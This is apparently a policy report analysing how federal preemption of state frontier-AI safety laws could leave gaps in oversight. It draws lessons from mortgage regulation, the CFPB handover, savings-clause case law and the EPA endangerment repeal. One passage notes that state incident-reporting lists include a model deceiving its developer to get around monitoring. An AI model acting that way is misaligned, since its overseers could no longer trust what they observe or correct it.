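The best evidence on what happens when the federal government displaces state law without supervising effectively comes from mortgages. North Carolina passed a broad law against predatory lending in 1999, and other states followed. These laws typically restricted harsh terms on high-cost loans, including prepayment penalties, which are fees for paying off a loan early.

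In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a rule that displaced most of these laws for the banks and their subsidiaries. The same rule forbade national banks to lend mainly on the value of a borrower's home without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. Both changes took effect on February 12, so the dates left no gap between the old laws and the new federal standard.

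The OCC had most of the capacity that CAISI lacks. It had legal authority, a steady income from fees, more than a thousand examiners and the right to inspect any national bank's books. But its federal standard was much more general than the state laws, and critics argued that it rarely took public action against predatory lending.

Economists could study the rule's effect because it covered only some lenders. State-chartered banks and independent mortgage companies still had to obey state law, and some states had no such law to displace. If national banks changed their lending more than other lenders did, and mainly in states with strong laws, the rule is the likely cause, since a nationwide housing boom would have affected both groups.

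In a 2012 article in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*, Lei Ding, Roberto Quercia, Carolina Reid and Alan White compared individual loans from before and after the rule. In states with strong laws, the national banks' loans fell in quality and became more likely to default.

*Partial Deregulation and Competition*, by Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar (*Management Science*, 2019), examines loan terms. After the rule, national banks in states with predatory-lending laws made significantly more loans with prepayment penalties, relative to national banks in states without such laws. In counties where national banks had a large share of the market, lenders still under state law responded by offering more of the risky features that those laws did not restrict, such as letting borrowers put off repaying the principal.

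A related paper by Di Maggio and Kermani gives the clearest estimate of the size of the effect, finding that the rule increased annual mortgage lending by 11 percent between 2004 and 2006. As a result, house prices grew about 3.3 percent a year faster, then fell sharply. Delinquencies dropped during the boom and rose in the bust, so someone judging the rule in 2006 might have concluded that it was working well.

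These results carry over to AI only in part:

- State lending laws banned profitable products, so ending them changed what lenders sold. The frontier AI laws mostly require disclosure, so ending them would probably change companies' behavior less.
- The economists had data on very large numbers of loans. There are only a few frontier developers, and a federal AI law would probably cover all of them at once, which would leave no comparison group.
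- The studies measure the combined effect of losing state law and getting weaker federal supervision. They cannot show how much harm a more active OCC would have prevented.

They do show that companies can respond within two years to a change in who regulates them, even when a federal standard applies from the first day. Even with money, staff and legal power, an agency can protect people less well than the states it displaced.

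### A planned transfer: the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

After the financial crisis, Congress moved most consumer protection work from the OCC and six other federal agencies to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 21, 2010 required the Treasury Secretary to choose a single transfer date between six and twelve months after enactment, and allowed a delay to eighteen months if the Secretary explained it to Congress. Secretary Timothy Geithner chose July 21, 2011.

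Until that date, the old agencies kept their duties. Existing rules then stayed in force under the new bureau, which had to publish a list of those it would enforce. Pending lawsuits continued, and some of the agencies' staff moved to the bureau. The bureau got its funding from the Federal Reserve, so it didn't need Congress to vote on its budget each year. State consumer laws also remained in force, because the act set only a minimum level of protection.

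The plan for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did not account for the lack of a director. In May 2011, 44 Republican senators announced that they would block any nominee until Congress changed the bureau's structure. The Dodd-Frank Act let the Treasury Secretary run the bureau in the meantime, but government inspectors concluded that this covered only the powers the bureau had inherited. It could enforce existing rules and examine large banks, but it could not begin to supervise payday lenders and other companies outside banking, or use its new power against abusive practices.

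The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had no director for the first 167 days after it took over powers from other agencies. President Obama then appointed Richard Cordray on January 4, 2012, while the Senate was on a break. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that three appointments Obama made to another agency that same day were invalid. By then the Senate had confirmed Cordray, and he had formally approved the bureau's earlier decisions.

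Oversight therefore continued well for old duties but poorly for new ones. CAISI would inherit no federal duties, and all its powers over developers would be new. The closest equivalent to the bureau's inherited rules would be the state laws, so a transfer date would protect the public only if those laws stayed in force until then. The House draft avoids the fight over a director because the Commerce Secretary would make the appointment without a Senate vote. But a Secretary who did not want the office to do much could leave the post empty.

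### Ways to bridge a shortage

#### State attorneys general

Congress can make a duty federal and let states enforce it alongside the federal government. In 2009, for example, it let state attorneys general sue under federal health privacy law. Connecticut brought the first case the next year, against an insurer that had lost a disk drive with patients' records. The same approach would help if the Justice Department were too busy or unwilling to sue an AI developer.

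States can sue only over violations they know about, so they would also need the incident reports. The House draft lets attorneys general opt in to receive them. But if a duty depends on a rule that CAISI has not written, states cannot enforce it through lawsuits.

#### Interim authorisation

Congress faced a similar problem with hazardous waste in 1976. Some states already had their own programs, and EPA needed years to build a federal one. Section 3006(c) of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act let a state apply to run its existing program in place of the federal one for 24 months if it could show that the program was "substantially equivalent." To run its program permanently, the state had to meet a stricter test, which included adequate enforcement.

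Companies had one regulator in each state, and the states had time to improve. Two years was too short for some of them, so in 1984 Congress extended the interim period to January 31, 1986. Congress also made new federal requirements take effect in every state at once from then on, with EPA enforcing them until a state was ready to do so.

An AI law could let California, New York and Illinois run the federal reporting program until CAISI was ready. Their own laws already use "substantially equivalent" as the test for accepting a federal standard, so lawyers would know the phrase. Congress could also let a report to one state count in all three, which would address the companies' main complaint. It could not force the states to take part, because the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not order state officials to run a federal program. The hazardous waste law offered states grants, and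 an AI law might need to do the same.

#### Fees

Frontier developers could easily pay for their own oversight. Six companies sharing IFP's $84 million equally would pay $14 million each. That is 2.8 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the largest companies. A fee based on revenue would be fairer to smaller developers.

The House draft lets CAISI charge fees to auditors and large developers. But CAISI must set the fees by rule, after public comment, so the money could arrive years after the agency first needs it. Congress could avoid this delay by writing the first year's fee into the statute.

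Fees can also make an agency reluctant to upset the companies that pay them. Banks can choose between state and federal charters, and JPMorgan Chase and HSBC both moved their main banks to national charters in 2004, which increased the OCC's income. A frontier developer could not switch regulators this way under a single federal law, so the risk would be smaller.

#### Certified readiness

Congress can also delay a new regime until someone confirms that the agency is ready. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 did this for the board it created to oversee the auditors of public companies. The SEC had 270 days to determine that the board had "the capacity to carry out" its work and enforce the law, and it did so on April 25, 2003, one day before the deadline. American audit firms then had 180 days to register with the board, and state licensing of accountants continued throughout.

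The SEC's review is a better model for AI than FDA's finding on food labels, because the SEC was judging a separate body and the statute required it to consider capacity. FDA judged its own rules and refused to consider enforcement. For CAISI, a useful test might require a permanent director, a working channel for reports, a minimum number of qualified staff and an exercise with a simulated incident.

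It is hard to choose who should certify that the agency is ready. A Commerce Secretary who wanted state laws to end would be tempted to approve CAISI too early. The Government Accountability Office would be more independent, but it answers to Congress, and in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court barred Congress from giving its head the power to execute the law. A safer design would require the Accountability Office to publish its own assessment before the Secretary certifies, and let states challenge the decision in court.

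### The supply of auditors

Even if CAISI is well funded, it could lack auditors to license. The organisations with the most experience testing frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research, are small, and they study models more than they audit companies. A full audit would also have to check a company's security and governance, and whether its staff follow its published framework.

Large accounting firms have thousands of auditors who know how to check a company's internal controls, but few who can judge a test of an AI model's bioweapons knowledge. Some also do business with AI developers. PwC, for example, agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. The Illinois ban on financial interests between auditor and developer could rule out a firm with an arrangement like that.

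Demand for specialists would be small by the standards of financial auditing. If ten developers each needed ten specialists for three months a year, the total would be 25 staff years, the same number that the administration's request would add to CAISI in 2027. But the auditors, CAISI, the state offices and the developers would all be trying to hire the same people, and the developers can pay the most.

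A law can take effect before there are enough approved auditors to carry it out, as happened with the European Union's stricter rules for medical devices. When the rules began to apply in May 2021, manufacturers needed certificates from approved private bodies, but only about 20 bodies had been approved, and they could not process the applications in time. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and 2028 for most others. Many older devices stayed on the market under their old certificates, which kept treatment available to patients but delayed the stricter checks by years.

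A federal AI law could leave a similar gap. If it displaced the Illinois audit requirement and CAISI then took three years to license its first auditor, no developer would need an audit in the meantime. Congress could instead let auditors who meet the Illinois requirements work under provisional federal licenses, and require audits of the largest developers first.

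## What savings clauses preserve

A savings clause lists the state powers that Congress leaves in place. If CAISI takes years to license its first auditor, those may be the only powers anyone can use in the meantime. Savings clauses often protect less than they appear to, because courts can still find a conflict with federal law and because drafters tend to forget cases still open when state law ends.

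### Five kinds of savings clause

A savings clause can preserve:

1. General laws, which apply to every business, such as laws against fraud.
2. Named subjects, such as child safety or what a state government buys for itself.
3. Laws that a state passed before a cut-off date.
4. Claims for damages by people who have been hurt.
5. The power to penalise violations that happened before the state law ended.

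General laws could do a lot to regulate frontier AI. A developer that publishes a safety framework and secretly ignores it may be deceiving its customers, so an attorney general might be able to sue under a consumer protection law even if Congress displaced SB 53. But no general law requires developers to report AI incidents. State data breach laws, for example, cover stolen personal information, which doesn't include model weights.

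Courts can also refuse to protect a general state law when a state uses it to regulate the subject of the federal law. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), state attorneys general had used their consumer protection laws to write detailed guidelines for airline fare advertisements. The Supreme Court held that the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 displaced the guidelines, even though the act had a clause preserving existing remedies.

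Two 2026 House bills from Obernolte and Trahan combine several kinds of savings clause. The first is a June discussion draft, and the second is its narrower successor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July as H.R. 9925. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, section 9, covers transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting.

| What a clause could preserve | June draft, section 121 | FRONTIER Act, section 9 |
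|---|---|---|
| General laws | Laws "of general applicability" | Laws that do not target AI developers |
| Named subjects | Activities upon or after a model's deployment | Use of AI by deployers, protection of minors, state procurement |
| Laws older than a cut-off date | No clause | No clause, though the word "new" may work as one |
| Claims for damages | Common-law remedies | No separate clause, but negligence law is probably a general law |
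| Past violations | No clause | No clause |

### Claims for damages

#### Geier v. American Honda

In 1992 Alexis Geier crashed a 1987 Honda Accord in Washington, D.C. She and her parents sued Honda for negligence because the car had no airbag. The federal vehicle safety act of 1966 displaced state safety standards that differed from federal ones. But under its savings clause, complying with a federal standard did not exempt anyone from liability at common law, which judges develop through cases.

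In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court agreed that the savings clause kept damages claims outside the act's preemption clause. Honda still won, five to four. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for the majority that a savings clause does not stop a court from finding an ordinary conflict between a state claim and federal law.

The conflict came from the design of the Transportation Department's 1984 standard, which required manufacturers to put airbags or other automatic restraints in only 10 percent of their 1987 models and let them choose which kind. The department wanted a gradual phase-in, partly to hold down costs and partly because it feared that the public would turn against the devices. A legal duty to put an airbag in every Accord would have defeated that plan. The four dissenters considered the 10 percent a minimum, so they saw no contradiction in a claim for more airbags.

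The Court later limited the decision. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), a federal rule let manufacturers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for certain seats, and a family sued over a death in a seat with only a lap belt. The Court let the claim proceed because regulators had offered the choice mainly to save money and did not regard it as an important goal.

A lawsuit over a frontier model could raise the same question. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed auditors would assess whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If an auditor approved the safeguards and the model later contributed to a disaster, the victims could argue that releasing it was negligent. The developer would cite *Geier* to argue that Congress had deliberately accepted some risk in exchange for the benefits, while the victims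 would cite *Williamson* to argue that Congress had only set a minimum standard.

The savings clauses in both bills would give the victims limited help, because both begin with "Nothing in this section." They limit only the section that preempts state law, so a court could still find that the victims' claims conflict with the sections on safety frameworks and audits. The 2016 chemicals law has a much stronger clause for injury claims. It applies to the whole statute and to EPA's rules and risk evaluations, and it names negligence and failure to warn among the claims it protects.

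Both House bills would also make a licensed auditor immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. An auditor that followed the law and the federal rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct. There is a case for immunity, since a small auditor probably could not insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster. But immunity would remove one of the few reasons an auditor has to be strict with the company that pays it.

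#### Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine

In July 1995 Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a motorboat, and its propeller killed her. Her husband sued the maker of the engine, Mercury Marine, for selling it without a propeller guard. The Coast Guard had studied guards and decided in 1990 not to require them.

The Federal Boat Safety Act of 1971 bars states from setting boat equipment rules that are not identical to a federal regulation, but it has a savings clause for damages claims. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), Mercury Marine argued that the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards was itself a federal policy, which a verdict holding the company liable for not installing one would contradict. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The Coast Guard had found that the accident data did not justify a national requirement, which did not mean it wanted boats to be without guards or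 wanted to stop states from compensating injured people.

The family's claim survived, but Illinois might not have been able to require guards in advance. Read literally, the boat act would have displaced such a rule because no federal regulation matched it. A savings clause for damages claims can therefore let victims sue after an accident without letting states require the precautions that might have prevented it.

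That would matter more for frontier AI than for boats, because a developer may not be able to pay for a catastrophe. It would also be hard to prove what went wrong if the developer had never been required to report the warning signs.

### The cut-off date in the chemicals law

Section 18(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, as amended on June 22, 2016, lets states keep enforcing any restriction on a specific chemical that they adopted before April 22, 2016, whatever EPA later decides about that chemical. The timing of EPA's own action determines when newer state restrictions end, so whether a state's rule survives can depend on when the state adopted it.

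In 2011, for example, New York passed a ban on the flame retardant TCEP in products for young children. If EPA restricts TCEP, New York can keep enforcing its ban. A state that passed the same ban in 2017 might have to stop enforcing it.

Congress set the cut-off 61 days before the president signed, presumably to stop states from rushing through restrictions when the bill was close to passing. The clause also preserves restrictions that states had enacted by the cut-off but not yet put into effect, so states did not lose protection by giving companies time to prepare.

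Dates and wording would matter even more for AI, because there are only three frontier laws and they are all recent:

| Cut-off rule in a federal AI law | State laws it would preserve |
|---|---|
| Enacted before January 1, 2026 | California's and New York's original act, but perhaps not New York's March 2026 amendments |
| Enacted before July 1, 2026 | California's and New York's |
| Enacted before August 1, 2026 | All three |
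| In effect on December 31, 2026 | California's, and New York's only if its eight days in force in March still count |

The January 2026 date would cause the most trouble. New York's amendments rewrote much of the original act, so little of the law Congress had preserved would remain. New York could argue that the amended act is still the same law, while a developer could argue that it is a new one. Congress could avoid the dispute by naming the statutes it wants to preserve and stating whether later amendments are preserved too.

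Naming the three laws in a savings clause would prevent a gap in their coverage, but companies would have both state and federal duties indefinitely unless Congress set an end date for the protection.

### Cases and reports that are still open

Suppose thieves steal a developer's model weights in January 2027 and the developer fails to report it. Congress displaces state laws on March 10, and California's Attorney General learns of the theft in June. Whether the state can still seek a penalty depends on whether Congress included a clause about past violations.

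Congress has preserved pending lawsuits in some laws and ended them in others. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 preserved state taxes "accrued and enforced" before it became law and did not affect ongoing lawsuits over them. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 required courts to immediately dismiss any pending lawsuit against a gun company that was of a kind the act prohibited.

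Neither House bill's preemption section addresses lawsuits over past conduct, so a court would have to decide. The Attorney General could rely on *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), in which the Supreme Court said it would not read a statute to change the legal consequences of past conduct unless Congress had made that clear. The developer could reply that both bills forbid states to "enforce" certain laws, and that filing a lawsuit in June 2027 counts as enforcement at that time, regardless of when the theft happened.

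The developer could also cite *Hamm v. City of Rock Hill* (1964). South Carolina and Arkansas had convicted Black protesters of trespassing after sit-ins at lunch counters in 1960. While their appeals were pending, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which gave people a right to be served. The Court held, five to four, that the act ended the prosecutions even though the sit-ins came before it. But the act had made the protesters' conduct a protected right, and a federal AI law would presumably not create a right to conceal the theft of model weights.

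Federal drafters may overlook this problem because they rarely face it when they replace their own laws. A general federal statute preserves penalties when Congress repeals a federal law, unless Congress expressly provides otherwise, but it does not cover state laws that Congress displaces.

Investigations are easier to disrupt than lawsuits. An attorney general normally needs to suspect a violation of an enforceable law before demanding a company's documents. If the frontier law is no longer enforceable, the company could refuse, and the state would have to justify the demand under a general law, such as one on consumer deception.

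Even a clause preserving past violations would miss some incidents. Suppose a California developer discovers a serious loss of control on March 1, 2027. Its report is due on March 16, but Congress displaces the state law on March 10. The developer has not violated anything by March 10, so there is no violation to preserve, and it may never have to report the incident. Congress could close this gap with one sentence requiring developers to report every incident discovered before the state duty ended.

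The reports that states already hold should be safer. California exempts them from its public records law, and that exemption would survive because it binds state offices and places no duty on developers. State officials could still publish the anonymised annual summary, at least for the period when they received reports, but they would have no clear power to ask a developer for missing details.

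Federal officials would start with no records unless the states shared theirs. California law allows but does not require its officials to send incident reports to the federal government. The June draft protects state rules on handling information that states receive under the federal act, but does not mention information they collected earlier under their own laws. Congress could ask states to transfer their files and promise the same confidentiality, so that CAISI could check whether a new incident repeated an old one.

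### What "new" means in the FRONTIER Act

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act forbids states to "adopt or enforce" any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in its three subjects. The bill does not define "new." On a narrow reading, the word covers only duties that a state creates after the federal act becomes law, so California, New York and Illinois could keep enforcing their existing laws. On a broad reading, it covers any duty beyond what federal law requires, including those in the three states' laws.

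The ordinary meaning of "new" favors the narrow reading. A company that has reported incidents to California since January 2026 would not describe that duty as new in 2027. Judges also try to give every word in a statute some effect, and "new" would have none if section 9 ended existing laws as well as future ones.

Earlier proposals support this argument. The same sponsors' June draft, released seven weeks earlier, forbade states to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" certain laws. The sponsors then dropped the words "continue in effect", which clearly cover existing laws. The text of the 2025 moratorium quoted in Hung (2026) covered "any law or regulation" on AI and also did not contain the word "new".

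Other parts of section 9 favor the broad reading. The section bars states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them, and a ban on adopting them would mostly suffice if the section covered only future laws. It also preserves the states' power to enforce laws protecting minors from AI. States have already passed many such laws, which would not need this exception if section 9 left all existing laws alone. Neither argument is conclusive, since drafters often write "adopt or enforce" out of habit and add savings clauses to reassure allies.

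The best evidence for the broad reading comes from outside the bill. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office, the clause "is aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes," and its examples are SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Governors had signed all three before the sponsors introduced the bill. The sponsors would be unlikely to name these laws if they meant the clause to affect only later ones.

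Other statements also support the broad reading. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supports the bill, says the same in a press release from Jay Obernolte's office. Even opponents assume this reading. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that state laws would end at once.

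The narrow reading fits the words better, but the sponsors almost certainly meant the broad one. Courts usually start with the words. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Supreme Court focused on the plain wording of an express preemption clause and declined to presume that Congress wanted to preserve state law. That rule removes one argument the states would normally make, but it also gives less weight to a summary that Congress never votes on. The states would probably have a slight advantage before the current Court.

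The narrow reading leaves open when an obligation becomes new. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, a developer could argue that the Illinois audit requirement was still a new obligation when it took effect in 2028. Any reporting rules that New York's AI office issued after the federal act would probably be new even under the narrow reading.

A long dispute could open a gap in practice even if the states eventually won. Because the state penalties are small, a developer that relied on the broad reading could stop sending reports while the courts decided. An attorney general with few lawyers might also prefer to wait for another state to win first.

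The sponsors could prevent the dispute with a one-line change. To end the existing laws, they could delete "new" and name the date those laws stop applying. To preserve them, they could replace "new" with a cut-off date.

### What "specifically regulating" covers in the June draft

The June draft forbids state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." Law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), says this could displace several state laws on developers, including the three frontier laws. Few people dispute that, but there is disagreement about how many other state laws the draft would displace.

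#### Models and companies with no federal duties

The word "any" creates a coverage gap however courts read the rest of the clause. The draft would displace state laws on developing models of every size, but it would impose its federal duties only on companies that have trained a frontier model and had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year.

Models that design proteins or analyse DNA usually need far less computing power than frontier models. Some experts worry that such models could help someone make a dangerous virus. Under the June draft, a state could not require developers of these models to test for that risk before release, and the draft contains no federal duty that would replace such a requirement.

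The revenue threshold would also leave out some frontier models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws have no such threshold for frontier developers as a whole. A heavily funded start-up with no product could train a frontier model and have no federal obligations. Under the state laws it would at least have to report incidents, though it would face no civil penalty for failing to do so. The FRONTIER Act would cover this company because it dropped the revenue test for its basic duties.

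The draft's list of reportable incidents also differs from those in the three state laws, which include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. The draft leaves this out. Some cases would still qualify as a loss of control or a failure of safeguards, but the developer would have to decide whether they did. In other ways the federal list is wider, since stolen weights would count even if nobody was hurt.

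#### Bullock's functional reading

No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating," so no precedent settles its meaning. Bullock places it between two phrases that courts know. It is narrower than "relating to," which can reach any law with a connection to the subject, but broader than the CAN-SPAM Act's "expressly regulates," which depends on what a state law mentions on its face. Bullock therefore expects courts to look at what a law does and displace it if it works mainly as a rule about development, or if companies can realistically obey it only by changing how they develop models.

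The main precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding requirements on how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, and defended the ban as a rule about sales. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this defence, because it would let a state impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced without following that rule.

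On this reading, Bullock considers it almost certain that the draft would displace:

- Texas's AI law, known as TRAIGA, which among other things bans developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material;
- California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data;
- Colorado's SB 189, which covers automated tools used in important decisions about people;
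- some of California's privacy regulations on automated decisions.

Bullock is less sure about state laws on chatbots and children. These laws regulate the companies that operate chatbots, but companies may be able to meet some of the requirements only through model training.

#### The reply: "model" narrows the clause

Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a newsletter essay responding to Bullock, argues that this list is far too long. Bullock repeatedly writes about laws regulating "AI development," but the draft covers only developing an AI *model*, which it defines as the trained numbers. Only a few companies train frontier models, while a very large number build applications on top of models.

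The distinction matters because state laws use the same words differently. Colorado treats a company that builds a hiring tool with someone else's model as a developer. The June draft treats that company as using a model after its deployment, and it expressly preserves state laws on products and services that incorporate a model. According to the essay, TRAIGA also survives, partly because Texas's attorney general cannot seek civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed.

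The essay accepts that the draft probably reaches a few other laws, including parts of AB 2013 and a California privacy rule on training automated decision tools. It also accepts that Bullock's functional test could be right, but argues that the test would change little because few state laws have the effect of regulating model training.

The essay is more convincing about the list as a whole. Bullock calls the clause protecting post-deployment laws "somewhat opaque," but that clause covers most of what Colorado and Texas regulate, and a court could not ignore it. Bullock's use of *Harris* is still a good warning about laws that apply to a finished product but can be obeyed only during training.

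#### A test on a chatbot law

Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act applies to companies that offer chatbots to the public. According to Out of Control, these companies must make certain disclosures, have a protocol for users with suicidal thoughts, protect minors and provide privacy tools. The act also shields a model's developer from liability when another company's chatbot violates the law.

The table applies both readings of the June draft to two duties like Idaho's and two stricter ones that a state might add.

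| Duty | Bullock's functional reading | Out of Control's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to a machine | Survives | Survives |
| Detect suicidal messages and refer the user to help | Survives, since a filter outside the model can do this | Survives |
| Never produce sexual content for a minor | Falls if only retraining can achieve it | Survives, because the duty applies after deployment |
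| Test the model for harm to children before release | Falls | Falls if the company trained or fine-tuned the model |

The existing Idaho law therefore seems safe on either reading. A chatbot company can comply with it through warnings, filters and human review, without changing the model. Bullock is right that a stricter law could be at risk, though perhaps for a simpler reason than the functional test. The draft defines development to include deciding before deployment whether a model meets safety thresholds, which is the purpose of a pre-release test.

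The fourth duty would also produce an odd result, because the draft treats a company that fine-tunes an existing model as the developer of the fine-tuned version. A company that adjusted a model to make its chatbot more engaging could avoid the state's test, while a competitor using the same model unchanged might have to take it. The federal duties would not close this gap, because they concern catastrophic risk.

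The FRONTIER Act deals with this better. It names its three subjects and expressly preserves laws on protecting minors from AI, with no exception for duties on model developers. Bullock had written that replacing state catastrophic-risk laws with equivalent federal ones would be a reasonable compromise, and the July bill comes much closer to that.

It could still displace more than its sponsors intend. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that courts might apply it to laws protecting patients and consumers. The text partly supports this concern because its incident-reporting subject includes "safety or security incidents involving an AI model," even if the harm is not catastrophic, while the federal reporting duty covers only critical safety incidents at frontier developers.

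The problem could arise with California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, which from July 2027 requires operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. The duty covers adults as well as minors, so the clause on minors may not protect it. A company that trains its own model could argue that these referrals are safety incidents. The state could reply that the duty concerns running a chatbot, which the bill leaves to the states, and it would probably win. Limiting the bill's category of safety incidents to those with catastrophic potential would avoid this dispute.

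## Gaps that open after the handover

Even if state and federal duties overlap on the day of the handover, a gap can open years later. An agency can repeal its rule, a court can strike it down, the statute can expire, or Congress can stop funding the office that administers it. If the bar on state law outlasts the federal duty, the states cannot fill the gap.

### Suspended laws and extinguished laws

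If preemption only suspends a state law, the state can enforce it again once the federal bar ends. If preemption extinguishes the law, legislators have to pass it again, and the gap lasts until they do. American courts worked out in nineteenth-century bankruptcy cases which of these happens.

Many states had insolvency laws, which divided a failed debtor's property among the creditors. Congress displaced them with a national bankruptcy act in 1867, then repealed that act effective September 1, 1878. In 1884 the surviving partners of a New Orleans firm, A. Carriere & Sons, surrendered its property under Louisiana's insolvency law. A creditor named Tua, owed about $12,400, tried to seize some of it anyway, arguing that the Louisiana law was void because the state had enacted it while the federal act was in force.

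The creditor lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tua v. Carriere* (1886). Louisiana's law dated from 1817, so the federal act had only suspended it, and it revived when Congress repealed the act. The Court added that the result would have been the same if Louisiana had passed the law while the federal act was in force. The law would have had no effect where it conflicted with the act, then taken effect on repeal. The Court applied the same rule to Massachusetts in *Butler v. Goreley* (1892), reasoning that repeal had "removed an obstacle" and the state did not need to re-enact its law.

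It was not always clear that a federal bankruptcy act only suspended state insolvency laws. In *Meekins, Kelly & Co. v. Their Creditors* (1867), the Supreme Court of Louisiana treated such an act as repealing them. It pointed out that Louisiana's legislature had passed an act in 1843 to revive its own law, just after Congress repealed an earlier bankruptcy act. By 1881 the same court had decided that the state laws were only dormant, as Maine's highest court had in *In re Damon* (1879).

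A debtor's conduct during the suspension could still matter afterwards. *In re Damon* quotes a Massachusetts decision holding that the restrictions on cancelling a debtor's debts revived along with the law and applied even to acts during the suspension. But those restrictions decided who deserved relief. Fining a company for ignoring a duty that had no force at the time would be much harder to justify.

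### Vehicle emissions without a federal standard

Greenhouse gases from cars and trucks are the current test of these ideas. In 2009 EPA found that these emissions endanger public health and welfare, which required it to regulate them. In February 2026 it withdrew that finding and repealed every federal greenhouse gas standard for vehicles, saying Congress had never given it power to regulate these emissions in response to global climate change. According to EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), this lack of authority also left it no discretion to phase the standards out. The repeal took effect on April 20, 61 days after publication.

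#### The agency's position

EPA maintains that states still cannot set their own standards. Section 209(a) of the Clean Air Act bars them from adopting or enforcing "any standard relating to the control of emissions" from new vehicles that are subject to the act's vehicle provisions. EPA reasons that the vehicles remain subject to those provisions, so the ban continues to apply "by its own force," according to the law firm Butzel Long's summary, *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026). California can ask EPA for a waiver, but in June 2025 President Trump signed three congressional resolutions voiding waivers that the state had relied on.

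#### The states' position

The states' main reply is that EPA cannot give up its authority over these emissions and still use the same statute to keep the states out. Engels, Kranz and Mergen (2025) criticised the agency's claim in *EPA's proposed Endangerment Finding rescission*, while the repeal was still a proposal. New York has raised a similar point in a different case, in which the Justice Department is suing New York and Vermont over laws that charge oil and gas companies for climate damage. The department argued that federal law already regulates greenhouse gases comprehensively. New York's attorney general's office called this an "inconsistency," according to the Environmental Law Institute's *The Endangerment Finding Aftermath*.

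The wording of section 209(a) seems to favour EPA. The ban applies to vehicles subject to the act, and new cars still are, since they have to meet federal limits on other pollutants. The states' best answer is that "emissions" in the ban should cover only the pollution EPA may regulate under the same provisions. A court that accepted EPA's narrow view of its own power would have some reason to read the ban just as narrowly.

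Even if the states won that argument, they would face the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, which bars state laws related to fuel economy while a federal fuel economy standard "is in effect." The Justice Department is using this law to sue California over its clean car rules. The federal standards are still in effect, so they could block a state rule even though Congress cut the penalty for missing them to zero in July 2025.

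#### The litigation

Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington on February 18. Twenty-two states and several large cities followed in March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. EPA*. Some industry groups also filed petitions (Chemnick 2026, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*). Briefs were still being scheduled in June, according to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026).

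California and ten other states are separately challenging the resolutions that voided the waivers. At a hearing in February, the Justice Department argued that these states had no right to sue because their injuries were too speculative (California Insider, *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress*). Meanwhile, several states are continuing or expanding their own rules, according to Reuters' *EPA's endangerment finding repeal signals federal exit* (2026).

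The Washington case may never settle whether states can act, because it concerns only whether the repeal was lawful. If the challengers win, the federal standards return, but if they lose, courts may not decide whether states can act until a state adopts a standard without a waiver and someone sues. Congress could settle the question sooner, and the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) suggests specifying whether greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the act. To help the states, though, an amendment would also have to change section 209(a).

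#### How the wording decides the result

The dispute would be unlikely to arise under the vehicle safety act, because the Supreme Court held in *Myrick* that a suspended federal standard did not displace any state law. The table compares a ban on state laws about a subject with a ban that lasts only while a federal standard is in effect.

| What happens to the federal duty | Ban on a subject | Ban only while a federal standard is in effect |
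|---|---|---|
| The agency repeals its rule | States still barred | State law resumes |
| A court strikes the rule down | States still barred | State law resumes |
| The duty expires | States barred unless the ban expires too | State law resumes |
| Funding for enforcement stops | States still barred | States still barred |

The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would ban state laws on the development of AI models. A future Commerce Secretary could not repeal the draft's main duties, because the statute requires safety frameworks and incident reports. The audit system would be easier to undo, because CAISI needs rules to license the auditors. If CAISI repealed those rules without replacing them, no developer could get a valid federal audit, and the ban would still prevent Illinois from requiring its own.

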